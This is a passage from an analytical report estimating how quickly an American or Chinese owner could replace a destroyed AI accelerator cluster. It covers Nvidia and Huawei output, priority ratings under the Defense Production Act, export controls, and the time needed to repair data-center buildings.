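TSMC changed its allocation within days but took about five months to meet even its customers' minimum needs. That is close to the 24 weeks it takes to make an accelerator from a blank wafer. The chairman also said that chips take seven to eight months to pass through the car industry's supply chain, so the shortage at car factories eased even later.

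It is hard to say how much of this the governments caused. Carmakers were asking for the same thing, and TSMC had its own reasons to avoid a reputation for stopping car production. Car chips brought in only about 3% of its revenue in 2020, so even a large percentage increase was small relative to its whole business. Problems that TSMC couldn't have fixed also prolonged the shortage, including a winter storm in Texas, a fire at a Japanese chip plant and pandemic closures in Malaysia.

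The episode supports the idea that Taiwan would respond to a request for one cluster's worth of chips, since that is far fewer than the carmakers needed. But it gives no reason to expect new chips in less than about half a year. A request to favor one American AI developer over another would also be more divisive than the 2021 requests to help an industry that employs millions of people.

### How much time a rating saves

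In the replacement formula, a government priority rating can raise s, the owner's share of output, and can start deliveries to an owner whom Nvidia would otherwise leave in the queue. It doesn't shorten L, the remaining processing time, and it may lengthen D, the time to reach a decision.

The table assumes that Nvidia diverts finished packages, which need four more weeks of assembly and installation, and that the site installs 15,000 accelerators a week.

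| How the owner gets its chips | Weeks before diversion starts | Weeks until all 100,000 are running |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia agrees voluntarily | 2 | 13 |
| DX rating, with fast agencies | 4 | 15 |
| DX rating, with a three-month decision | 13 | 24 |
| Ordinary queue | No diversion | 21–47 |

If Nvidia is willing to help, a rating saves no time, but its liability shield can still protect Nvidia from claims by customers whose chips arrive late. If Nvidia is unwilling, a quick DX rating would save between 6 and 32 weeks. An owner who could get near the front of the ordinary queue would gain nothing from a rating decision that took ten weeks.

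The government might well be slow to act. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) found that no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response when someone targets data centers. The owner would first have to find an agency to sponsor it, and that agency would have to explain why this company deserved help. A company that already held a large defense contract would have a sponsor from the first day.

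A very high share of output is also of little use to a B300 buyer, because the site can't install the accelerators that fast. Priority helps most when the owner wants a new model that is still scarce, such as Rubin. With 10% of Rubin output, the owner would wait 10 to 20 weeks for the 28,600 it needs. A rating that gave it half of the output would cut the wait to two to four weeks. With four weeks to decide and four for assembly and installation, the cluster would be complete after 10 to 12 weeks instead of 18 to 28.

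### Taking over installed accelerators

The quickest way to get accelerators is to use ones already running in someone else's data center. Title I covers services as well as goods, so an agency could place a rated order for computing time with a cloud company, which would have to serve that order before its unrated customers. The owner could load its checkpoints and resume work within days of getting access, although nobody has tested whether a rated order can displace a customer in the middle of a contract.

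Seizing the machines would need a different law. Title II of the original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills without permission from Congress. If Congress authorized a seizure, the Constitution would require fair compensation.

Moving the machines would also save little time, because new chips would arrive almost as soon. Workers would have to disconnect about 1,390 racks, ship them and install them again. Installation alone would take 7 to 13 weeks at 7,600 to 15,000 accelerators a week. It would be better to leave the racks where they are and change who uses them.

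| | Redirecting new deliveries | Taking over installed accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the owner can start work | About 8 weeks with a DX rating | Days after the decision |
| Who loses | Many buyers, each by a few days | A few users, who lose running work at once |
| Cost at $4 per accelerator-hour | Delay costs that buyers bear themselves | About $67 million a week in rent |
| Legal footing | Ordinary use of Title I | Untested for services, and seizure needs a new law |

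A government in a hurry could combine the two by giving the owner borrowed accelerators for the 15 weeks until the replacements were running, at a cost of about $1 billion. This would make sense only for urgent work, because the borrowed accelerators' existing users might have an important training run of their own.

### Objections to putting one buyer first

Putting the owner first would delay each delivery to Nvidia's other customers by less than five days. No single customer would lose much, but until Nvidia can make extra chips, they would together be 100,000 accelerators short. At $4 an hour each, those accelerators are worth about $3.5 billion a year.

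A similar order hurt a smaller buyer far more in December 2020, when Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, a drug for thyroid eye disease. Its contract manufacturer had to put rated orders for COVID-19 vaccines first, and patients had to wait until the following spring. An agency could avoid this by telling Nvidia to spread the delay over its largest customers instead of canceling one small customer's entire delivery.

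Displaced buyers would probably get no compensation. During the First World War, the government took a steelmaker's whole output, and a customer with a valuable contract for some of that steel sued. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had only frustrated the contract and owed the customer nothing. Suing the supplier isn't promising either. In 1976, a federal appeals court overturned a large award to Eastern Air Lines, whose jets had arrived late because McDonnell Douglas put military orders first during the Vietnam War. The court accepted even informal government requests as an excuse for the delays.

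A rival AI developer might still sue the government, arguing that helping one commercial company isn't national defense. Courts usually defer to the president on that question, so the rival would probably lose, but even a short injunction would add to D. In February, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that using the act against Anthropic risked a massive legal fight. A rated order for standard products gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it, especially if Nvidia cooperates.

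Allies may also resent being pushed back. In 2021, American priority ratings on vaccine supplies left foreign manufacturers short of filters and other materials, and the head of the Serum Institute of India publicly asked President Biden to release them. The US government released some after infections surged in India. Delaying accelerators by a few days wouldn't cause comparable anger, but repeated orders from the US government might, because foreign buyers would start to doubt any delivery date from an American company.

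Using the act could also weaken political support for it. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that turning the law against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Using the act to replace a cluster that a foreign military had destroyed would be easier to defend than using it to force a company to change its product, though it would be harder to defend if the cluster's owner was a political ally of the administration and the owner's rivals were not.

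The owner should also consider that the officials who approve a DX rating can demand something in return, such as access to models or a share of the new cluster's computing time. Anthropic's experience in February suggests that a company in a dispute with the Pentagon would get its rating late, with conditions, or not at all.

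## Replacing a cluster in China

China's government could give the owner of a destroyed cluster other companies' chips with little legal difficulty, but China makes only a small fraction as many accelerators as Nvidia sells, and US export controls bar Chinese companies from buying B300s or Rubins. The owner would mostly have to rely on Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce to Huawei.

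### How many Ascends replace 100,000 B300s?

Huawei's main accelerator for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR has a cheaper, slower type of memory. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth. The table uses the 950DT.

| What has to match | One B300 | One Ascend 950DT | 950DTs that replace 100,000 B300s |
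|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit computing | 15 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 750,000 |
| 8-bit computing | 5 petaflops | 1 petaflop | 500,000 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 96 GB | 300,000 |
| Memory speed | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 200,000 |

The owner needs 500,000 Ascend 950s to replace the standard example's 250,000 H100-equivalents on the 8-bit measure. The older Ascend 910C counts for about 0.8 H100-equivalents, so about 320,000 would nominally be enough. But the 910C has no 8-bit format, and Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, so a run that depends on 8-bit arithmetic would need twice as many 910Cs.

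The number of chips needed should fall in 2027. Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), and Huawei's roadmap calls for performance to double with each generation. About 250,000 of the new chips would be enough. But they use the same manufacturing process as the 950, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package, and the owner would still need about as many wafers.

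A Chinese company is also unlikely to lose this much at one site. The large Huawei site mentioned earlier has only a third of the standard example's computing power.

### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships. The memory comes from several sources:

| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
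|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The stockpiled parts Huawei uses to build the 910C are nearly gone. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI projects that Huawei will use up its share during 2026. Huawei also got around the controls to obtain more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC. The Decoder reported in 2025 that analysts expected those to run out within nine months. An owner who loses a cluster in December 2026 therefore can't count on stockpiled parts to replace it.

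**Logic wafers** now come from SMIC, China's leading foundry. It can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it makes Ascend dies on a 7 nm process with low yields. SMIC doesn't publish those yields, but a rough calculation is possible. If defects are spread evenly,

yield of a large die = (yield of a small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

In one example, Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip. The Ascend 950's dies are about 400 mm² each, so the same process would yield about 35%. A wafer has room for 68 pairs of dies, one pair per accelerator. If 80% of the packages also work, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, each wafer gives about 19 finished accelerators, and making 500,000 accelerators takes 26,000 wafers. If the die yield is between 20% and 50%, the total is between 18,000 and 46,000 wafers.

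SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and smaller processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Filling the order would therefore take about 13 days of SMIC's advanced output, compared with one day of TSMC's output for the B300s.

**High-bandwidth memory** is much scarcer. The 2026 supply of Chinese HBM is enough for 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, so supplying 500,000 would take 25 months at that rate. Nearly all of this memory comes from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027.

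CXMT's newest memory is still hard to make. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported small quantities of HBM3E, the type in the B300. In October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) put the yield at 20–30%. Improving yields may be CXMT's quickest way to increase output, since going from 25% to 50% would double it from the same number of wafers.

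**Packaging** is a relative strength for China. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import many of the machines they need. But at a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have to start packaging 625,000 950DTs to get 500,000 good ones, and the 125,000 failures would waste 500,000 HBM stacks.

### Is memory or logic the binding constraint?

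Epoch AI names HBM as the binding constraint in 2026. The wafer calculation supports this, because all the Ascend 950s that Huawei plans to make in 2026 would use about 55,000 SMIC wafers, which is less than one month of advanced capacity.

Other analysts see the foundry SMIC as the bottleneck. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes it as a more immediate limit than chip design. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter, so it has little to spare. According to Tom's Hardware, Cambricon, which aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, is competing with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

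Both views can be right for different chips. The 950PR needs no HBM, so SMIC's wafer output may well limit how many Huawei can make. Smaller designers may also struggle to get wafers at all. Training clusters need fast memory, so HBM is the tighter limit for them.

A Chinese owner couldn't replace its cluster just by moving to the front of the queue, because the chips it needs don't exist yet. An American owner mainly has to get Nvidia to fill its order first.

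### Months of national output

The number of months depends on which chips count as replacements:

| Output counted | H100-equivalents a year | Months to supply 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese designers, 2026 | 1.1 million | 2.7 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 880,000 | 3.4 |
| Huawei without the 950PR, 2026 | 500,000 | 6 |
| Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, 2027 | 400,000–500,000 | 6–7.5 |
| Huawei chips with Chinese HBM, 2026 | 120,000 | 25 |

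The 2027 row is a rough projection. If it takes five months to get from memory wafer to finished chip, about three and a half times as many CXMT wafers should end up in accelerators in 2027 as in 2026. If Huawei also keeps making the 950PR at the same rate, its total output in 2027 would be close to the 2026 level, because the growth in Chinese HBM roughly makes up for the lost stockpile.

Replacing the cluster would therefore take an estimated three months of China's entire accelerator output, with a range of two to seven months. The high end applies if the owner needs chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia makes the same amount of computing power in a week or less.

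The next table applies the replacement formula to Huawei's average output in 2026, allowing two weeks for the decision and four for assembly and installation. The actual wait would be longer, because no government would want to give one owner all of that output.

| Owner's share of Huawei's output | Weeks of deliveries | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 148 | 154 |
| 25% | 59 | 65 |
| 50% | 30 | 36 |
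| 100% | 15 | 21 |

By the same formula, an American owner that received 10% of Nvidia's output would replace its cluster in 16 weeks. The Chinese owner would need longer than that even if it received all of Huawei's output.

Diverting unfinished chips helps less in China than in the United States. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make, from starting the wafer to finishing the package. With five to eight months of output in process, Huawei's supply chain holds unfinished chips equivalent to roughly 370,000–590,000 H100s. The cluster's owner would need between two-fifths and two-thirds of them, compared with less than 3% of Nvidia's unfinished chips.

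Installation could take longer than production. Huawei's new systems hold 64 accelerators per rack, so 500,000 would fill about 7,800 racks, more than five times as many as the B300s. A site that finished 210 racks a week would need 37 weeks to install them all. The government could shorten this by dividing the accelerators among several sites.

The old building might not have enough power either. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 910Cs, draws roughly 560 kilowatts. At that rate, 320,000 910Cs would need about 470 megawatts, more than twice as much as the B300 servers.

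### Where the production estimates disagree

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarizes a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. With two dies per package, 1.6 million dies make 800,000 accelerators, about half of Epoch AI's 1.5 million.

Part of the gap may exist because Bloomberg's sources described a plan made before Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. The Wall Street Journal also reported 1.5 million. If Huawei made only the 600,000 910Cs, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, replacing the cluster would take more than six months of its output.

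The estimate of smuggled memory is even weaker. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative. Huawei's own statements don't resolve this uncertainty, though the company admitted in September that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Which foreign chips can China import?

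In December 2026, the only powerful Nvidia accelerator that Chinese companies can legally import is the H200, and only with permission from both governments.

The United States has reviewed H200 exports case by case since January and has approved ten Chinese buyers. But on November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

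Beijing also limits imports because it wants companies to depend less on American technology. It has let several large internet companies import only about 10,000 H200s each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland.

As a result, about 600,000 H200s are held up in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is more than twice the 250,000 needed to match the standard example. If this stock is real, it is a Chinese owner's best source of replacements, and Beijing could release it with a single decision.

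The estimate of the stock's size is uncertain because it comes from two unnamed people. In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia's reported sales to China in the two quarters to October total at most $3.3 billion, or about 130,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia or its intermediaries may still own most of the rest. These chips could account for many of the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025.

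Even a real stock of chips would be hard to rely on. The Information reported that total Chinese approvals might stay below 200,000, which is fewer than the owner needs. The US licenses cover particular buyers, and the US government could withdraw them in a crisis. The Chinese government could still move the chips, since they are already in China, but only once, because no new chips would arrive to replace them.

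Chinese companies can also buy weaker Nvidia products that meet the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards. These probably lack the fast memory and direct links that large training runs need, but companies could use them to run finished models, which would free up better chips for training.

### Smuggling and renting abroad

Smugglers bring better chips into China. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If each of those has eight accelerators, 100,000 would cost about 250 billion yuan, or nearly $40 billion, compared with $4.3 billion for the B300s at Nvidia's prices. An order that large would push prices up further and attract investigators.

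The amount of smuggled memory that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would be enough for only 80,000 950DTs, so 500,000 would take more than six years at that rate.

Until recently, renting computing power was an easier way around the controls. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on banned Blackwell systems, perhaps in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19 now targets such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

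The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation:

- An H100 has 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.
- A B300 has 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 units, so 200 reach it.

The standard example is 500 times that limit. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which should make smuggling through those countries harder. It tightens the checks that foundries and packaging companies make on chip designers, so Huawei would find it harder to use another company to get TSMC dies again.

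### How far can the government make up for low output?

The Chinese government's main advantage is its power over chips that already exist. A 2010 law lets it requisition civilian property during a defense mobilization. Even without that law, it decides who may import H200s, and it has told companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models.

Since the start of 2024, Huawei has made Ascend chips with the combined computing power of about 1.6 million H100s, based on SemiAnalysis's unit counts for 2024 and 2025 and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. OpenAI's fleet alone has roughly as much. Reassigning 15% of Huawei's total would replace the computing power lost in the standard example, and the interrupted project could resume within days or weeks if its software already ran on Ascends.

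An owner who had trained on Nvidia chips would lose much more time. Huawei's software platform, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. The government would do better to reassign Nvidia chips from other Chinese companies to such an owner.

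The existing Ascends are also spread across many sites and owners. The government could clear a few large sites for the project and move their usual work to smaller ones, but it couldn't turn thousands of small groups of chips into one fast cluster.

Reassignment would leave China as a whole 250,000 H100-equivalents short. If CXMT beat its planned HBM yields by a fifth in 2027 and Huawei turned all the extra memory into accelerators, that would add about 90,000 H100-equivalents a year. Closing the gap would then take almost three years.

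## Peacetime and emergency estimates compared

An American owner is in a much better position than a Chinese one, because Nvidia makes 100,000 accelerators in about a week or less. An American owner that loses 100,000 B300s should have all the replacements running after about 18 weeks if Nvidia voluntarily diverts finished chips, 22 weeks if the government has to order the diversion, and 36 weeks if the owner waits in the ordinary queue. These middle estimates assume every chip factory is intact and, to begin with, a powered building is ready.

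### Three ways to get the chips

With a new order, the owner buys from Nvidia or a server maker and waits its turn. In a commercial diversion, Nvidia or another buyer agrees to let the owner have packages meant for someone else. With government priority, the Defense Department gives the owner's order a DX rating, which is possible only if the Defense Production Act stays in force. The share s again counts only chips that the owner wasn't already going to get.

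All three scenarios use the replacement formula with the installation limit:

T = D + L + N/min(sR, I)

Each cell below gives the values for the low, middle and high estimates of T.

| | New order | Commercial diversion | Government priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: weeks until the owner gets a claim on finished packages | 10 / 22 / 36 | 2 / 4 / 8 | 4 / 8 / 13 |
| L: weeks from finished package to running rack | 4 / 4 / 13 | 4 / 4 / 13 | 4 / 4 / 13 |
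| s: owner's share of output | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| R: Nvidia's weekly output, in thousands | 200 / 150 / 100 | 200 / 150 / 100 | 200 / 150 / 100 |
| I: accelerators installed per week | 15,000 / 10,000 / 7,600 | 15,000 / 10,000 / 7,600 | 15,000 / 10,000 / 7,600 |

For a new order, D is the lead time quoted in November minus four weeks for assembly and installation. The quotes ranged from 14 to 40 weeks, and the middle estimate uses 26, where the ranges for the GB300 and the B300 meet. For a commercial diversion, D ranges from the time needed for a quick agreement with Nvidia to eight weeks for talks with another buyer. A rating takes between four weeks and three months.

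Four weeks for L may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a quarter passes between a chip's sale and first use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a lag of several months. Some of that delay probably comes from unfinished buildings, which these scenarios exclude, so only the high estimate uses 13 weeks.

Epoch AI's chip sales table offers another check on R. By its estimate, Nvidia sold about 888,000 Blackwell accelerators in the third quarter of 2025, or 68,000 a week. Nvidia's data-center revenue has since grown by about 110%, which would mean 143,000 a week at constant prices. That is close to the middle value of 150,000, although both estimates rest on similar price assumptions. A fire wouldn't raise R quickly. According to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026), the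 extra supply Nvidia is paying for will arrive from 2027 through 2028.

The results, in weeks after the loss, are:

| Low / middle / high | First 10,000 running | First 50,000 running | All 100,000 running |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order | 15 / 27 / 50 | 17 / 31 / 56 | 21 / 36 / 62 |
| Commercial diversion | 7 / 9 / 22 | 9 / 13 / 28 | 13 / 18 / 34 |
| Government priority | 9 / 13 / 27 | 11 / 17 / 33 | 15 / 22 / 39 |

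The low estimates match the earlier figures for a site that installs 15,000 accelerators a week. The middle estimates are longer because they assume 10,000 a week, which is closer to what xAI achieved at Colossus.

A government priority rating is no faster than a voluntary deal with Nvidia to divert chips, because the site can install only 10,000 accelerators a week, however large the owner's share of the supply. If Nvidia refuses, the rating saves about 14 weeks compared with a new order.

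Recent orders fit the scenario's range of 21 to 62 weeks for the ordinary queue. Suppliers expect to complete most projects signed in the past two quarters in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (2026). On that schedule, an order signed in early June would take 43 to 69 weeks, and one signed in late November would take 18 to 44 weeks.

The owner can resume important work well before the last delivery. The first 10,000 accelerators could continue the interrupted training run at roughly a tenth of the old speed. With a commercial diversion, they would be running after about nine weeks.

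### Losses of 400,000 and 1,000,000 accelerators

Losing 400,000 B300s would be about the same as losing one of the biggest sites in the world. A loss of 1,000,000 would be more than OpenAI's whole fleet and more than any single site holds, so it would have to involve several sites.

One building crew couldn't install that many accelerators in a reasonable time, so the next table assumes that the owner spreads them over several halls, with one crew for every 100,000. It gives the middle estimate in weeks, with the low and high estimates in brackets.

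| | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order | 36 (21–62) | 53 (34–89) | 93 (64–149) |
| Commercial diversion | 18 (13–34) | 35 (26–61) | 75 (56–121) |
| Government priority | 22 (15–39) | 22 (15–39) | 25 (18–46) |

The time for a new order or a commercial diversion rises steeply because the owner gets only 15,000 accelerators a week, however many it needs. Deliveries take longer than the initial wait once the loss exceeds

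N = (D + L) × sR

For a new order, that is 26 × 15,000 = 390,000 accelerators. The owner's place in the queue matters most up to that number, after which its share of output matters more. The threshold is 120,000 with a commercial diversion, because the initial wait is only eight weeks, and 900,000 with government priority.

Growth in Nvidia's output would shorten the longest times. If output keeps rising by 12% a quarter, delivering 1,000,000 accelerators would take 53 weeks instead of 67, and the total time for a commercial diversion would fall from 75 weeks to about 61.

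The 25-week estimate under government priority is less certain than the table suggests. Nvidia's other customers would get only half of its output for about three months and end up almost seven weeks behind schedule. They would object much more strongly than they would to a delay of a few days, and the government might settle for a smaller share. With 25% of Nvidia's output, the owner would need 39 weeks.

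Other chip designers couldn't fill the gap either. One million B300s equal about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts the combined shipments of Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Even if all four had sold everything to this owner, they would have needed more than one and a half quarters to supply that much.

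### Does Rubin shorten the wait?

Matching 100,000 B300s takes 28,600 Rubins if the owner's work can use 8-bit arithmetic, or 62,500 if it relies on 16-bit arithmetic. Whether replacing the B300s with Rubins saves time depends mainly on how many Rubins Nvidia is making when it reaches the owner's order.

Nvidia's revenue suggests that it shipped 14,000 to 29,000 Rubins a week in the October quarter, and the table uses 20,000 as the current rate. For new orders, the table also includes a case in which output has reached 100,000 a week by delivery. It uses an assumed lead time of 26 weeks for new Rubin orders, the same as for the B300.

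| Weeks until the cluster is complete | 100,000 B300s | 28,600 Rubins | 62,500 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New order, 100,000 Rubins a week | 36 | 29 | 32 |
| New order, 20,000 Rubins a week | 36 | 40 | 57 |
| Commercial diversion, 20,000 Rubins a week | 18 | 22 | 39 |
| Government priority, 20,000 Rubins a week | 22 | 15 | 18 |

For a commercial diversion today, B300s are the better choice. With government priority, Rubin is the better choice, because half of its current output is just enough to keep one installation crew busy.

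Rubin needs HBM4 memory, and late HBM4 deliveries could keep Rubin output near today's level. An owner that placed a new order for 62,500 Rubins would then wait 57 weeks instead of 32. A shortage of 3 nm wafers would have the same effect.

In April, TrendForce (2026) cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 high-end GPU shipments from 29% to 22%, and even that now looks high. If Nvidia ships about 6 million such GPUs this year, 22% would be 1.3 million Rubins. Nvidia shipped at most 380,000 in the October quarter, so it would have to ship roughly 100,000 a week for the rest of the year to reach that total. A steep increase is still likely, since Nvidia planned to raise Rubin volumes in the fourth quarter and again through the first half of 2027, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*.

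Packaging makes little difference for a single cluster, because even the larger order needs only a few percent of a month's capacity. It matters more after a loss of 1,000,000 B300s. Replacing those with the same model takes about 70,000 CoWoS wafers (more than half of TSMC's monthly capacity) and 36% of a quarter's HBM. The 286,000 Rubins that match their 8-bit computing power need 24,000 to 37,000 wafers and 10% of a quarter's HBM. At 100,000 Rubins a week, a new order for 286,000 would take about 55 weeks instead of 93.

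### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the middle estimate for a commercial diversion and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Weeks for 100,000 | Weeks for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 75 |
| Nvidia diverts nothing, and the owner waits 14–40 weeks for its first chips | 24–50 | 81–107 |
| The diverted chips start as blank wafers (L = 28) | 42 | 99 |
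| Finished packages take 13 weeks to start running | 27 | 84 |
| The decision takes 2–8 weeks | 16–22 | 73–79 |
| Each crew installs 7,600–15,000 a week | 15–21 | 75 |
| The owner gets 5–50% of output | 18–21 | 21–141 |
| Nvidia makes 100,000–200,000 a week | 18 | 58–108 |

For 100,000 accelerators, replacement time depends most on whether the owner can get chips that are already finished. Waiting in the queue can add up to 32 weeks, and starting from blank wafers adds 24. Nvidia's exact output, R, is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation, but it has no effect within this range because even 10% of the lowest estimate is enough to keep the installers busy.

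For 1,000,000, the owner's share of output matters far more than anything else. The difference between 5% and 50% is 120 weeks.

More than one row can also apply at once. If Nvidia's finished stock has already gone to customers and the decision takes eight weeks, both delays add to the total. If installation is slow and the share is small, only the slower of the two rates affects the total.

### Why the answer is neither years nor days

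An owner might be able to replace a destroyed cluster before 2030 even though SK hynix's memory is effectively sold out through 2029. Much of that memory goes to Nvidia, which decides which of its customers get the finished accelerators.

If the first delivery came 26 weeks after the order, a new order of 100,000 accelerators would take two years only if the owner received fewer than 1,300 a week, or under 1% of Nvidia's output. A small company with weak credit might receive that few, but one of Nvidia's main customers very likely would not.

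The time needed to replace the world's loss is better described as "years". The earlier estimate for replacing 100,000 accelerators was 80 to 86 weeks, at 2,000 extra accelerators a week. At the same rate, replacing 1,000,000 would take about ten years.

Nvidia produces 100,000 accelerators in less than five days, but replacing that many would take longer because it takes roughly 28 weeks to go from a blank wafer to a running rack.

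Diverting finished packages avoids most of that time. If Nvidia decided on the first day to give the owner its entire output, the first rack would still need four weeks of assembly, shipping and installation. The last rack would be ready after almost five weeks if the site could install any number at once, or after about 11 weeks if it could install 15,000 accelerators a week.

### When the building sets the pace

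So far, a powered and cooled hall has been ready for the new racks. If the hall becomes ready only B weeks after the loss, installation can't begin until both the hall and the first racks are there:

T = max(B, D + L) + N/min(sR, I)

The building is therefore the limiting factor when B is greater than D + L. In the middle estimates, that threshold is 8 weeks for a commercial diversion, 12 weeks for government priority and 26 weeks for a new order. The repair times in this table are only examples.

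| Where the 100,000 accelerators go | B in weeks | New order | Commercial diversion | Government priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished hall | 0 | 36 | 18 | 22 |
| A hall that needs moderate repairs | 13 | 36 | 23 | 23 |
| A hall that needs major repairs | 39 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| A new building | 57 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

The figure for a new building is 13 months, because the first Abilene building took 16 months and three of those were spent filling it with accelerators. An existing industrial building can be much quicker to prepare. xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into the original Colossus, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days.

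An owner that needs nine months to repair or build a hall gains nothing from moving up the queue, because the first chips from a new order placed on the day of the loss would probably arrive before the hall was ready. Nvidia would also have little reason to divert chips to an owner with nowhere to put them. Access to another finished hall would save such an owner more time than a DX rating.

### How long Amazon's Gulf data centers have been down

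The best recent evidence on damaged sites comes from the Iranian attacks on Amazon's cloud data centers in March 2026. Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies so that a failure in one zone shouldn't stop the others.

Objects struck one of Amazon's zones in the United Arab Emirates at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1 and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut power to the site and its generators. On March 2, Amazon attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones had directly hit two sites in the Emirates, and another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it.

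Wang's *Iran conflict threatens Gulf data center boom as attacks mount* dates the strike in the Emirates to March 8, but Amazon had already been posting about the damage for a week by then.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Amazon first estimated that restoring power and connections would take "at least a day". It then stopped giving a timeline, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*.

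| Date | What Amazon reported or what happened |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Objects hit a site in the Emirates, and the fire department cuts its power |
| March 2 | Damage at two sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain |
| April | A second zone in Bahrain fails, and the whole region goes offline |
| September 15 | Amazon can't restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of three zones in the Emirates |
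| Early 2027 | Amazon plans its next update on Bahrain |

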